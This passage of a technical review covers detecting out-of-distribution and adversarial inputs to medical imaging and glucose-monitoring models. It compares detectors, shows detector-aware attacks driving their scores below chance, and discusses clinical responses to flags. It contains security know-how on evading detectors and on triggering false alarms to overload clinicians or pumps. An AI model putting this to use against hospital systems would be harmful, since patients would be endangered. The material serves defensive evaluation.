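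Later results show the same gradient. In *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a simple classifier distinguished retinal photographs from other images with an AUROC of 100%. It used 39 hand-designed measurements, such as how round the picture was and whether its corners were dark. When Zamzmi and colleagues tested a detector built on adult chest X-rays, it flagged 98.4% of images that were not chest X-rays. It flagged 85.4% of children's chest X-rays while also flagging 14.9% of the adult ones.

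Out-of-distribution detection can be even harder on three-dimensional scans. In *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues (2023) tested six established detectors on models that outline lung nodules on CT or a type of benign tumor on brain MRI. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the best detector designed for segmentation missed 31% of abnormal scans on average, and the best of the others missed 59%. They report these figures as false positive rates at a true positive rate of 95%, where a "true positive" is a normal scan that the detector lets through.

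They then built a much simpler detector, which counts how many points in a scan have each level of brightness and compares the result with the training scans. It missed only 25%. The averages hide large differences, as these miss rates at a 5% false alarm rate show:

| Abnormal scans | SVD (compares network features) | MOOD-1 (trained on artificial anomalies) | Brightness counts |
|---|---|---|---|
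| Chest CT from other scanners | 89% | 73% | 88% |
| Chest CT with COVID-19 | 75% | 51% | 54% |
| CT of the liver | 13% | 56% | 51% |
| Brain MRI from other scanners | 0% | 15% | 0% |
| Brain MRI with simulated patient movement | 58% | 73% | 0% |

The share of scans a detector flagged had little to do with how much the change in the scans harmed the clinical model. On CT scans from other scanners, the overlap between the model's outlines and the correct ones fell from 0.50 to 0.18, yet every detector missed most of these scans. On brain MRI scans from other scanners, the overlap barely changed (0.92 to 0.89), yet two of the three detectors in the table flagged every scan, which would mostly create unnecessary work.

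*OpenMIBOOD* compared 24 methods on microscope images of tissue, videos of gallbladder surgery and brain MRI. The Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues, which combines several layers, was the best at finding images that were abnormal but similar to the training data. Its average AUROC was 96.1%, compared with 80.7% for the next best method. However, its layer weights were fitted on examples of abnormal images, and it mostly responded to changes in equipment. It separated tissue images almost perfectly when both the scanner and the cell type had changed, but did much worse when only the cell type had changed.

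Confidence scores did badly in *OpenMIBOOD* too. A model trained to name surgical instruments was on average 79% confident when it predicted "grasper" on familiar videos, but 94% confident when it wrongly applied that label to robotic instruments from operations on pigs. Scores based on the model's output tended to do better on everyday photographs, while feature-based scores tended to do better on medical images, so rankings from everyday photographs are a poor guide to which scores will work in a hospital.

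### The invisible gorilla

Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* that abnormalities are often easier to detect when they resemble what the model was trained to look at, the opposite of what one would expect. They trained skin cancer classifiers on photographs without ink marks, then tested whether 40 detectors could flag photographs with ink. The AUROC of Mahalanobis distance was 31.5% higher for red ink, which is close to the color of the lesions, than for black ink.

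The name comes from a psychology experiment. Participants counted passes between basketball players in white shirts, and many failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit walking through the scene.

To check that color was responsible, Anthony and colleagues digitally recolored the color charts that appear in some skin photographs, and most detectors again did worse when the chart's color was unlike a lesion's. They also trained networks to recognize an enlarged heart, which looks bright on a chest X-ray, and added small squares to the images. Bright squares were easier to detect than dark ones, but this reversed when they darkened the hearts and retrained the networks.

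A likely reason is that Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to directions in which legitimate images vary a lot. In the skin classifiers, the features most sensitive to the marks' color tended to lie in those directions, so even a large difference in color added little to the distance. Feature-based methods lost an average of 7.1 percentage points of AUROC on dissimilar colors, compared with 1.5 for methods based on the model's output. Removing the five most color-sensitive directions narrowed the gap for several methods. Varying the colors during training helped some methods and hurt others.

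The study did not include attack inputs, but its results imply that an attacker might avoid detection more easily with a visible black patch than a red one. A hospital that tests its detector only with red marks would overestimate the detector's performance. Missed marks can also do harm without an attacker. Black ink lowered the classifier's accuracy by 9 percentage points and purple ink by 20.

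### A new scanner, a rare disease or an attack

A new scanner, a rare disease and an attack can all trigger the same alarm, and the score doesn't show which one did. Zamzmi and colleagues make the same point about children's X-rays, where differences in patient age, hospital or imaging technique could each have caused their detector's response.

A new scanner can suddenly raise the number of false alarms. Suppose the hospital with 100,000 scans a year buys a scanner that will produce 20,000 of them, and the detector flags all 20,000. This is realistic, because in *OpenMIBOOD* the best detector perfectly separated brain scans made on an unfamiliar machine from normal ones. The hospital would then have 22,400 false alarms a year, and only about one flag in 2,400 would be an attack.

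Raising the threshold until the new scans pass would also let through more attacks on scans from the old machines, so each scanner needs its own threshold. This creates a small weakness if the software reads the scanner's name from the image file, because an attacker who can edit the file can choose the more lenient threshold.

### Who gets the false alarms

A threshold that produces the right number of false alarms overall can still harm some patients more than others. Suppose 90% of a hospital's patients belong to one group, with a false alarm rate of 2%, and the other 10% belong to another, with a rate of 12%. The overall rate is 3%, but of the 3,000 false alarms a year, 1,200 are in the smaller group. If each false alarm delays a diagnosis or leads to a repeat scan, patients in the smaller group face six times the risk of these harms as patients in the larger one.

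This can happen whenever a group is rare in the training data, because the detector has few examples from which to learn what is normal for that group. Meissen, Breuer and colleagues (2024), in *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection*, measured the effect using chest X-rays. They trained detectors only on healthy patients and used them to find disease, so a false alarm was a healthy person flagged as sick. They varied each group's share of the training data from 0% to 100% while keeping the total number of images fixed.

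The detectors' performance for a group rose almost linearly with the group's share of the training data. Even when the training data included as many women as men, the detectors performed better for men in all three datasets.

Meissen and colleagues defined a subgroup AUROC to measure this, combining the detection rate for all patients with the false alarm rate for one group. An ordinary AUROC calculated within each group can miss the problem. If every score in a group rises by two points, the group's sick and healthy patients remain as well separated as before, but more of the healthy patients score above the shared threshold.

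*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 117 models that diagnose disease from chest X-rays. At the two hospitals that recorded race, none of the models had a significant difference in AUROC between race groups. However, 107 of them had a significant difference in false positive rate at one hospital, with a median difference of 12 percentage points, and 54 did at the other, with a median of 6. The study didn't test attack detectors, but a detector with one threshold for everyone could also raise more false alarms for some groups than for others.

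Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining the threshold for each group before retraining a model. Meissen and colleagues point out that separate thresholds are often impractical. The hospital may not know which group a patient belongs to, and every combination of age, sex and race would need its own threshold, leaving fewer patients to set each one. In a security detector, a higher threshold for one group also makes attacks on that group's scans easier to miss. Collecting more legitimate data from the group and refitting the detector avoids this trade-off, although the results for women suggest it may not remove the whole difference between groups.

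### Control charts for drift

A threshold goes out of date as patients and equipment change. Statistical process control, which factories use to notice when a machine is going out of adjustment, can show when to set a new one. Zamzmi and colleagues applied two kinds of control chart to the average detection score of each day's images. The simpler chart raises an alarm if a day's average is more than three standard deviations from normal. The other, called CUSUM (cumulative sum), adds up small deviations from day to day:

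S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − μ − k)

Here x_t is the average score on day t, μ is the normal average, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation, often half a standard deviation. The chart raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit, commonly four standard deviations. A matching sum is used to detect scores that are too low.

If a software update raises the daily average by one standard deviation, CUSUM grows by about half a standard deviation a day and passes its limit on the ninth day. The simpler chart has a 2.3% chance of raising an alarm on any given day, so it would take about six weeks on average to detect the change. But CUSUM also raises more false alarms. If the daily averages are independent and normally distributed, these settings produce one about every 168 days when nothing has changed, compared with every 370 days for the simpler chart.

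Zamzmi and colleagues simulated 60 days of monitoring at 100 images a day. In the CT test, at most 1% of the images showed the wrong view in the first month and 3% to 5% in the second. CUSUM raised an alarm two days after the change, while the simpler chart raised its first on day 34. When children's X-rays entered a stream of adult ones, CUSUM responded quickly, but it had raised some false alarms before they appeared.

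Neither chart would help against the attacker who alters 10 scans a year, because one altered scan every five weeks barely affects a daily average. A chart could expose a clinic that uploads altered photographs in bulk if the defender plots each clinic separately. If one of five equally busy clinics changes, the overall average moves only a fifth as far as that clinic's own average. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation with a model that predicts how breast cancer will respond to treatment, in which monitoring each site separately detected changes better than pooling all the sites.

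Separate charts leave fewer images in each batch, which can itself cause false alarms. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) reports that the population stability index, a common measure of drift, often raised false alarms when batches had fewer than about 200 samples. A site that does 40 scans a day would need five days to collect that many. Stricter limits reduce false alarms but delay real ones. At one setting, *KAISEN*'s monitor detected 40 of 48 artificial shifts, after about 3,000 patients on average, and raised 27 false alarms. A stricter setting eliminated false alarms in one group of patients but would have let a faulty model keep scoring patients for longer.

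Zamzmi and colleagues consider it an advantage that control limits can adjust to recent data. This is also a security risk, because an attacker who starts with small changes and gradually increases them could shift the limits. A hospital can reduce the risk by updating its limits only with scans it has checked and by continuing to compare new scores with those from the original held-out data.

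## Testing against attackers who know the defense

A detection rate measured with a standard attack describes only the inputs that the attack produced. The attack searches for a change that fools the clinical model, without trying to evade the detector. Suppose, hypothetically, that a million altered versions of an X-ray stay within the perturbation budget and reverse the diagnosis, and that a detector flags 99.9% of them. PGD may produce only versions that the detector flags, in which case the measured detection rate would be 100%. But the detector would still miss 1,000 versions, and an attacker would need to find only one of them.

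A detector-aware, or adaptive, attack searches for inputs that fool the model without triggering the detector. Standard attacks tend to stand out because nothing limits how far they shift the model's features from their usual range, but an attacker who expects a detector has a reason to keep that shift small.

### The medical detectors, tested again

Yao and colleagues tested several detectors on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and CT scans of brain hemorrhages, first against four standard attacks and then against versions of the same attacks designed to avoid detection. The attacks could change each pixel by at most 1/256 of the brightness range. The attacker knew the clinical model's parameters but not which detector was in use.

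Most of the detectors had AUROCs near 100% against the standard attacks. Against the new versions, all but one of the 68 AUROCs fell below 80%. These are the results for PGD, with the standard version first:

| Images | Kernel density | LID | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 99.4%, then 73.4% | 99.6%, then 73.2% | 100%, then 4.2% |
| Chest X-ray | 100%, then 82.3% | 100%, then 49.1% | 100%, then 0.0% |
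| Brain CT | 100%, then 61.5% | 100%, then 49.3% | 100%, then 0.0% |

Mahalanobis distance did far worse than guessing because it rated the altered images as more normal than the legitimate ones. At a threshold that flagged 10% of legitimate images, it caught no altered images in any of the 12 tests. Kernel density still had an AUROC of 73.4% on the retinal photographs, but it caught only 13.2% of the altered images when it flagged 10% of the legitimate ones.

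A defender could catch these inputs by flagging images that look too typical. The detectors were trained on standard attacks, so retraining them on the new inputs might also help. The attacker could adjust the attack again in response to either change. The brain results come from fewer than 80 scans, but the other two datasets were larger and show the same pattern.

Detectors for sensor data have had less of this testing. *ROAST* assumed an attacker who ignores the detector. Tariq, Le and Woo (2022), in *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability*, attacked detectors for satellites and computer servers directly. They changed readings by at most 0.1 standard deviations, which would be 4.5 mg/dL for a patient whose glucose has a standard deviation of 45 mg/dL. Some detectors' performance fell to as low as 0%.

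Tariq and colleagues also tried the opposite attack, making a detector used for a Korean satellite classify entire stretches of data as abnormal. The same attack on a patient's glucose monitor could cause so many false alarms that the patient ignored them.

### Sixteen detectors under standard attacks

Many OOD detectors fail even against an attacker who ignores them. Lorenz and colleagues tested 16 detectors that work with an already trained classifier. They used FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and a version of PGD that alters only one visible patch, without limiting how much the patch changes. The table gives AUROCs for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, with a perturbation budget of 4/255 for FGSM and PGD. Relative Mahalanobis distance is the Mahalanobis distance from a class minus the distance from the training data as a whole.

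| Detector | FGSM | PGD | PGD, patch only | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 52.9% | 99.95% | 90.0% | 49.2% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 73.3% | 95.2% | 51.0% | 65.1% |
| Nearest neighbors | 68.4% | 55.7% | 48.4% | 58.1% |
| Gram matrices | 59.7% | 0.07% | 4.4% | 55.0% |
| Best of the other twelve | 74.4% | 40.8% | 41.2% | 65.5% |

Thirteen of the 16 detectors did worse than guessing against PGD. Mahalanobis distance detected PGD and patches well, but it was no better than guessing against FGSM or DeepFool. The FGSM result is surprising because Lee and colleagues had reported 99.94% for FGSM on CIFAR-10, where Lorenz and colleagues got 79.2%. Part of the gap may be because Lee and colleagues used attack examples to weight the layers.

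The patch results also matter for clinical use. Fourteen of the 16 detectors scored below 50% on this test, and a fifteenth scored 51%, even though one would expect a visible patch to be easy to detect.

The paper also reports results for a smaller version of ImageNet and for a second kind of network. The two sets of figures are identical to the last decimal place, so at least one set must be a copying error.

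Lorenz and colleagues propose four levels of testing:

1. Use strong attacks at full strength. FGSM is too weak because it takes only one step.
2. Use several models and realistic images, not just a small network trained on CIFAR-10.
3. Plan for attempts to get around the detector, for instance by an attacker who approximates its gradients.
4. Attack the detector itself, either with detector-aware attacks or by altering unfamiliar images until they pass as familiar.

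They want every new OOD detector to undergo at least the level 1 tests, and they don't consider level 4 the ultimate goal for OOD detection. That is reasonable for a detector meant to catch stray X-rays. A detector that a hospital relies on for security needs level 4, because the lower levels don't require testing against an attacker who tries to evade it. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska reached level 2 with their noise test, using three networks and three kinds of medical image, but all four of their attacks were standard.

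### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting attack inputs is closer in difficulty to diagnosing them correctly than it seems. Detection seems easier because the detector only has to flag that something is wrong.

Call an X-ray protected if two conditions hold. The model must diagnose the original correctly without the detector flagging it, and every altered version within the budget must either trigger the detector or get the correct diagnosis. Suppose a clinical model and its detector protect 90% of X-rays at a budget of 8/255, or eight brightness levels. Tramèr shows how to build a classifier from them that never flags anything and still gets at least 90% of X-rays right under any attack of up to 4/255:

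1. Run the model and the detector on the image. If the detector doesn't flag it, give the model's diagnosis.
2. If the detector does flag it, search all the images within four levels of it for one that passes.
3. Give the model's diagnosis for the image that passed. If there isn't one, guess.

If an attacker alters a protected X-ray by up to four levels per pixel and the altered image passes in step 1, its diagnosis is correct, because the protection covers every image within eight levels of the original.

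If the detector flags the altered image, the search in step 2 will find an image that passes, because the original X-ray passes and is within four levels of the altered image. The search might return a different image, but that image is also within four levels of the altered one, so it differs from the original by at most eight levels. For example, if the attacker raises a pixel from 100 to 104, the search might return an image in which that pixel is 107, seven levels from the original. The classifier correctly diagnoses every image that passes the detector and is within eight levels of a protected X-ray, so it diagnoses the returned image correctly.

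No hospital could run this classifier, because it would have to search too many images. In a grayscale image of 256 by 256 pixels, each pixel has up to nine possible values within four levels of its current one, so the number of images to search has more than 62,000 digits. But the classifier needs no more training data than the detector did, and Tramèr cites evidence that lack of data limits robust classifiers more than lack of computing power does. A claim that a detector protects 90% of images at 8/255 should therefore be as surprising as a claim that a classifier gets 90% right at 4/255. On CIFAR-10, the best classifier trained without extra data got about 79% right at 4/255.

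### Checking published claims

Tramèr used this result to check 14 published detectors. Few papers report the share of protected images, but one can estimate a minimum from the usual error rates:

protected share ≥ 1 − (false alarm rate + miss rate + model's error rate)

One CIFAR-10 detector had a false alarm rate of 20% and missed 19% of attack inputs, and the classifier's own error rate was 5%. Subtracting these three rates from 100% leaves at least 56% of inputs protected. The best known classifier protected 10% at half the perturbation budget.

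Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than any that existed. They include three of the scores that researchers have used most on medical images:

| Score | Images | Protected share implied by the paper | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | At least 81% | 59% |
| Kernel density | CIFAR-10 | At least 43% | 36% |
| LID | Handwritten digits | At least 99% | 72% |

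Most of the 14 papers tested detectors only against fixed attacks but treated the results as if they applied to every attack. Researchers later broke several of these detectors with stronger attacks.

A paper that reports only an AUROC doesn't provide enough information for this check, and many medical papers report little else.

### What the proof does not rule out

The proof does not rule out reliable detection, and it also works in reverse. Given a classifier that withstands changes of 4/255, a defender could build a detector for changes of 8/255 by flagging every image that has a differently classified image within 4/255. Adding a detector can therefore, in principle, double the size of the changes that a defense withstands. However, it also causes more false alarms, because the detector flags legitimate images on which the classifier is not robust.

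Defenses with mathematical guarantees fit this pattern. On CIFAR-10, one classifier is provably correct on 39% of images under perturbations of up to 4/255, and one detector provably protects 37% of images under perturbations of up to 8/255.

The argument would be weaker if more computing power at the time of diagnosis could replace more training data. It also doesn't cover patches, because researchers usually measure a patch by how many neighboring pixels it covers, and sizes measured this way don't add up as the proof requires. For example, two small patches in opposite corners of an image don't make one patch of twice the size.

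The proof also covers every altered image within the limit on changes, whether or not a real attacker could find it. A detector could therefore fail Tramèr's standard and still stop an attacker who has little access to the model.

For medical images, the comparison depends heavily on the budget. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) tested classifiers on five standard collections of medical images at 4/255, using AutoAttack, a set of strong attacks. Ordinary classifiers had a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) of 0%. Adversarially trained classifiers kept 57% to 74%, compared with 73% to 84% on unaltered images. A claim that a detector protects 95% of these images at 8/255 would therefore be hard to believe.

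But many medical detection studies use a budget of about 1/255. At that budget, the matching classifier in Tramèr's argument would have to withstand changes of only half a brightness level per pixel. Adversarial training may well achieve that, so the argument gives little reason to doubt a good result at 1/255. Such a result still needs a direct test. The detectors that Yao and colleagues tested at almost exactly this budget did badly.

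### A checklist for published tests

Someone who is deciding whether to trust a published detector can ask six questions:

1. *Were the attacks and patients in the test new to the detector?* Neither should have played a part in choosing its settings.
2. *Did the test include small budgets as well as large ones?* Standard attacks are hardest to detect when the changes are small, while a detector-aware attacker benefits from a larger budget. On CIFAR-10, Yao and colleagues doubled the budget from 8/256 to 16/256. The AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose from 91.4% to 99.0% against a standard attack, but fell from 82.7% to 76.4% against an attack designed to avoid detection.
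3. *How often did the attacks fail to fool the clinical model?* In the tests by Lorenz and colleagues, FGSM fooled the CIFAR-10 classifier on only 59% of images. A paper should report failed attacks separately from successful ones.
4. *What was the detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate that a hospital could tolerate?*
5. *Did anyone try to beat the detector with full knowledge of it?* The attack should target the detection score directly and take enough steps to find a weakness if there is one.
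6. *How many attack inputs fooled the model and also passed the detector?* Suppose an attack fools the model on 90% of images and gets 40% past the detector. The share that does both could be anywhere from 30% to 40%, and this is the share that could harm patients.

Most of the medical studies fail the fifth question, and even a detector-aware test can be too weak. Tramèr describes a detector for handwritten digits that reportedly missed at most 5% of detector-aware attack inputs, at a false alarm rate of up to 20%. The test allowed changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker could therefore have replaced a 3 with a genuine image of another digit, which the detector would have had no reason to flag. The attack used in the test must have failed to find this easy option.

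Unlike most work on medical defenses, *Medical Aegis* (2021) tested its defense against attacks designed with knowledge of the detector. The defense combines a component that makes the clinical model's features harder to manipulate with a detector trained to recognize traces of attacks, especially in the model's early layers. It reportedly stopped most attack inputs, including those from the strongest detector-aware attack tested. The result would be more convincing if another team had designed that attack.

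### Attackers with less access

A common objection to these tests is that few real attackers would have the clinical model's parameters. Yao and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew only the type of network and transferred attack inputs from a substitute model, with a budget of 4/256. The table gives the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance and the share of images on which the attack fooled the clinical model. Each cell lists the result for the standard attack first, then the result for the version designed to avoid detection.

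| Network and images | Mahalanobis AUROC | Attacks that fooled the model |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, retina | 100.0%, then 9.1% | 83.2%, then 68.2% |
| ResNet-50, chest X-ray | 95.4%, then 85.9% | 85.8%, then 76.4% |
| VGG-16, retina | 89.6%, then 18.2% | 88.6%, then 73.2% |
| VGG-16, chest X-ray | 89.2%, then 8.6% | 98.3%, then 88.9% |

An attacker's limited access does help the defender. Avoiding detection made the attack less successful against the clinical model in all four cases. The detector still worked fairly well in one case but did far worse than guessing in the other three. Yao and colleagues trained the substitute models on the same data as the real models, so an outsider without that data might do worse.

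Keeping the detector secret offers limited protection. In these experiments, the attack inputs got past several kinds of detector even though the attacker never knew which one was in use. A hospital has no reason to publish its detector's settings, but it should choose a detector that still works if they leak.

### Several detectors at once

Another defense is to use several detectors, so that an attacker who gets past one may still trigger another. *RAID* (2025) provides some evidence from a neighboring field, the detection of AI-generated images. It tested seven detectors. An attack with full access to any one of them reduced that detector's AUROC to 5% or less, but each attack fooled at least one other detector no more than 7.5% of the time. Attacks usually transferred only between detectors built on similar networks.

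The detectors in Yao and colleagues' study all relied on the clinical model's own features or outputs, and the same attack weakened all of them. This suggests that using different kinds of detectors matters more than using many, so a hospital would probably gain more by combining a feature-based detector with one that examines the raw image. An attacker who knows about both can try to evade them at once, but must then meet more conditions within the same limit on changes to the image. Adding detectors also increases false alarms, unless the hospital sets each one to flag fewer images.

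### Detectors trained to withstand attacks

Some researchers have tried to train OOD detectors that an attacker can't manipulate. Most use adversarial training to teach the detector to score altered images correctly.

"Correctly" means something different here than in attack detection. In this research, a small change doesn't affect whether an image counts as familiar. An altered retinal photograph is still a retinal photograph, so a perfect detector of this kind would let it pass, even if the change reversed the diagnosis. The detector is meant to stop an attacker from disguising an irrelevant image as familiar or causing false alarms on familiar images. A hospital using such a detector would still need another defense against altered scans.

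Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, found that earlier attempts had not achieved even this aim. Some had been tested only against very small changes, and others only against attacks on the classifier instead of the detector, which is a weak test. One method had an AUROC of 81% when the attack targeted the classifier, but 54% when it targeted the detection score. The team attacked the detection scores directly on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, to make familiar images look unfamiliar and vice versa. Almost every detector did worse than guessing. The AUROC of Mahalanobis distance with a standard vision transformer fell from 99.5% to 0.0%.

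Azizmalayeri and colleagues' own detector, ATD (adversarially trained discriminator), takes its features from a network that has already been adversarially trained. A second network generates artificial features meant to resemble those of familiar images, and the detector learns to tell the real features from the artificial ones. It also trains on altered versions of real familiar and unfamiliar images. Its AUROC was 94.3% without an attack and 69.3% with one. Attacks with limited access to ATD did much less damage. When the team made the attack inputs on other detectors and transferred them to ATD, its AUROC stayed between 86% and 93%.

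ATD uses pictures of food as its real unfamiliar images. Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2025) argue in *RODEO* that such examples work best if they are close to the familiar images but not the same. Suppose a detector uses one feature, which averages 0 for familiar images and 3 for the unfamiliar ones it will receive in use, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. An attacker can shift the feature by 0.5. If the unfamiliar training images also average 3, the detector's boundary is halfway between the two averages, at 1.5, and an attacker can get 16% of unfamiliar images past it. If the unfamiliar training images average 5, the boundary moves to 2.5 and 50% get past.

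*RODEO* creates its own out-of-distribution examples. It finds words related to the familiar class, such as "nail" for "screw", adds descriptions such as "broken screw", and uses an image generator to change familiar images to match. For a chest X-ray model, the equivalent might be X-rays of other parts of the body rather than unrelated photographs.

Both methods did worse in later tests. Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, used CIFAR-10 as the familiar images and the similar CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar ones. Under attack, ATD's AUROC was 37.1% and *RODEO*'s was 37.8%. ATD's earlier figure of 69.3% was an average over several sets of unfamiliar images, including handwritten digits, which are easy to tell from photographs.

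Mirzaei and Mathis's method, AROS, adds a step after the network computes an image's features. This step gradually moves the features toward one of two resting points, one for familiar images and one for unfamiliar ones. Training makes these points stable, so features that an attacker has shifted slightly should still end up at the right one. AROS needs no real unfamiliar images because it creates artificial features in regions where familiar ones are rare. It reached 80.1% under the same attack.

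They also ran a medical test with brain scans from ADNI, a large Alzheimer's research project. They treated some of the classes in the data as familiar and the others as unfamiliar, and averaged the results over ten random splits. CATEX, a detector without adversarial training, is included for comparison:

| Detector | AUROC without an attack | AUROC under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CATEX | 86.9% | 0.1% |
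| ATD | 68.3% | 33.9% |
| *RODEO* | 75.5% | 24.6% |
| AROS | 80.9% | 61.7% |

AROS is clearly the best of these under attack, but its score of 61.7% is not far above guessing. At a false alarm rate a hospital could accept, it would probably miss most of the disguised scans. Its results may also get worse when other teams attack it, as happened to ATD and RODEO.

Newer tests on other kinds of images show similar limits. *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2025) retested three older detectors trained for robustness. Under strong attacks, their AUROCs were between 2% and 30% on CIFAR-10, though two stayed above 65% on handwritten digits. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) reports better results for a detector of defects in manufactured goods. Its AUROC on one standard dataset was 97.7% without an attack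 and 67.1% under a detector-aware attack with a budget of 8/255.

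## Acting on a flagged input in the clinic

Most flags will be false alarms, so the response to a flag has to be safe for an ordinary patient and still stop an attacker. It also has to work when someone triggers the detector on purpose, which is much easier than evading it because random noise or an unrelated photograph is enough.

### What to do after a flag

The simplest response to a flagged input is to withhold the prediction. A radiologist in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained that diagnostic software always gives an answer, and a detector allows it to give none. But attackers can learn from refusals which alterations fail, so software reveals less if it shows the same "please retake" message for blurred photographs and suspected attacks.

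Repeating the measurement works if the attacker altered only the first file, but not if the attacker controls the camera or the software that handles every upload.

The best way to tell an attack from a natural shift is to compare the file the model received with the scanner's original copy. If the copies differ, something changed the file on its way to the model. If they match, a new machine or a rare disease is the more likely explanation, though an attacker may have interfered before the scanner saved its copy.

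In the hospital with about 3,000 false alarms a year, the detector flags 9 or 10 of the 10 attacked scans. If the attacker altered all 10 after they left the scanner, and routine processing has changed 1% of the legitimate files, an automatic comparison of the flagged files with their originals would find about 40 mismatches. Roughly one in four would be an attack. Security staff can investigate 40 cases a year, but they would soon start ignoring flags if they received eight a day.

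Clinicians can take over the diagnosis in the meantime. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* gives some support for sending them the difficult cases. It compared physicians with a model that detects acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung failure, on chest X-rays. The model was unsure about one-fifth of the X-rays. On those, physicians were right 69.8% of the time and the model 59.6%, although the margins of error overlap. However, a hospital can't rely on the model's uncertainty to detect attacks, because PGD attacks usually make the model confident.

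### An emergency scan, a screening program and an insulin pump

Suppose a hospital's software reads 100 head scans a day and moves 10 with suspected bleeding to the front of the radiologists' queue. If it sent flagged scans to the back, a false alarm could delay treatment for a real bleed, and an attacker could cause that delay just by triggering the detector. Moving flagged scans forward without a diagnosis is safer. At a false alarm rate of 3%, this adds about three scans to the urgent group. An attacker who triggered a flag on all 100 would make them all urgent, and the software would no longer help radiologists decide which to read first.

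A screening program for diabetic retinopathy can usually wait a few days to review a flagged photograph, so its main constraint is staff time. If it processes 100,000 photographs a year, flags 3% of them and needs two minutes of a specialist's time for each, the reviews take an extra 100 hours. An attacker who raised the share to 30% would increase that to 1,000 hours, and patients with real disease would wait longer. If most of the flags come from one clinic, the program can hold back that clinic's uploads and keep processing the rest.

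An insulin pump may have to respond to a flagged glucose reading within minutes, while the patient is asleep. It can return to a preset background rate, skip any correction dose based on that reading, and prompt the patient to do a finger-prick test. Stopping all insulin is not a safe default, because someone with type 1 diabetes can become dangerously ill within hours without it. The finger-prick test uses a separate meter, so an attacker who has intercepted the sensor's wireless link can't change the result, but patients may skip the test if alarms are frequent.

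| Response | Emergency head scan | Screening photograph | Insulin pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the prediction | Yes, but keep the scan near the front of the queue | Yes | Yes, and return to the preset rate |
| Repeat the measurement | Rarely, because it costs time and radiation | Yes, preferably with another camera | Yes, with a finger-prick |
| Retrieve the original | Yes, while a radiologist reads the scan | Yes, before recalling the patient | Only if the sensor stores its readings |
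| Send to a clinician | Immediately | Within days | After repeated flags; too slow for a single dose |
| Alert security staff | If the files differ | If the files differ or one clinic has many flags | If the sensor and finger-prick keep disagreeing |

In all three cases, the fallback has to be something the hospital or patient could tolerate for a whole day. Otherwise an attacker can do serious harm just by triggering false alarms.

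### How people respond to a confidence score

Software can also show the prediction with a warning and leave the decision to the user. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest a display that gives the probability of tuberculosis as 75% and the confidence in that prediction as low.

Park and colleagues tested such a display on 192 members of the public recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. (The paper counts 155 men and 67 women, a total of 222, so at least one of these numbers is wrong.) Participants were 42.7 years old on average, and each received $3 for a 15-minute survey. The team chose laypeople because it was interested in health apps that consumers use without a doctor.

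Each participant saw 24 simulated results from models for skin images, lung sounds and movement data. Half of the results came with a confidence score. The inputs were either familiar or unusual, and the diagnoses either positive or negative. The survey always gave the model's accuracy as 90%. Participants rated how much they trusted each result and whether they would make a medical decision based on it.

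The confidence score was a detection score converted to a scale from 0 to 100, on which the most normal 95% of legitimate inputs scored 90 or more. The table gives the effect of showing this score, measured by r, which is similar to a correlation. By convention, an r of 0.1 is a small effect, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large.

| Results | Effect on trust | Effect on medical decisions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.393 | 0.178 |
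| Familiar data, high score | 0.475 | 0.200 |
| Unusual data, low score | 0.317 | 0.158 |
| Positive diagnosis | 0.394 | 0.258 |
| Negative diagnosis | 0.393 | 0.100 |
| Skin images | 0.436 | 0.225 |
| Lung sounds | 0.384 | 0.173 |
| Movement data | 0.361 | 0.133 |

High scores raised trust and low scores reduced it, but their effect on decisions was less than half as large, and was smallest for negative diagnoses. This is a concern for attacks that hide a disease, because a low score beside a false "healthy" result might not persuade many people to see a doctor.

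The scenarios were hypothetical, the data was not the participants' own, and their answers had no consequences. The study also tested unusual data but no attacks. Participants could sometimes see that an input was wrong, such as a face given to the skin model, but they could not have seen a pixel attack. An attack that got past the detector would score at least 90, so the display would increase trust in a false result.

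### Studies with clinicians

Later studies with clinicians have tested displays of model uncertainty, which are related to OOD warnings but not the same. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians made 270 evaluations of a model's outlines on MRI scans. Showing the model's uncertainty raised their average trust from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and shortened the average review from 45 seconds to 39. Higher trust and faster review are useful if the outlines are right. For security, it matters more whether physicians become more suspicious of wrong outlines, which an average rise in trust doesn't show.

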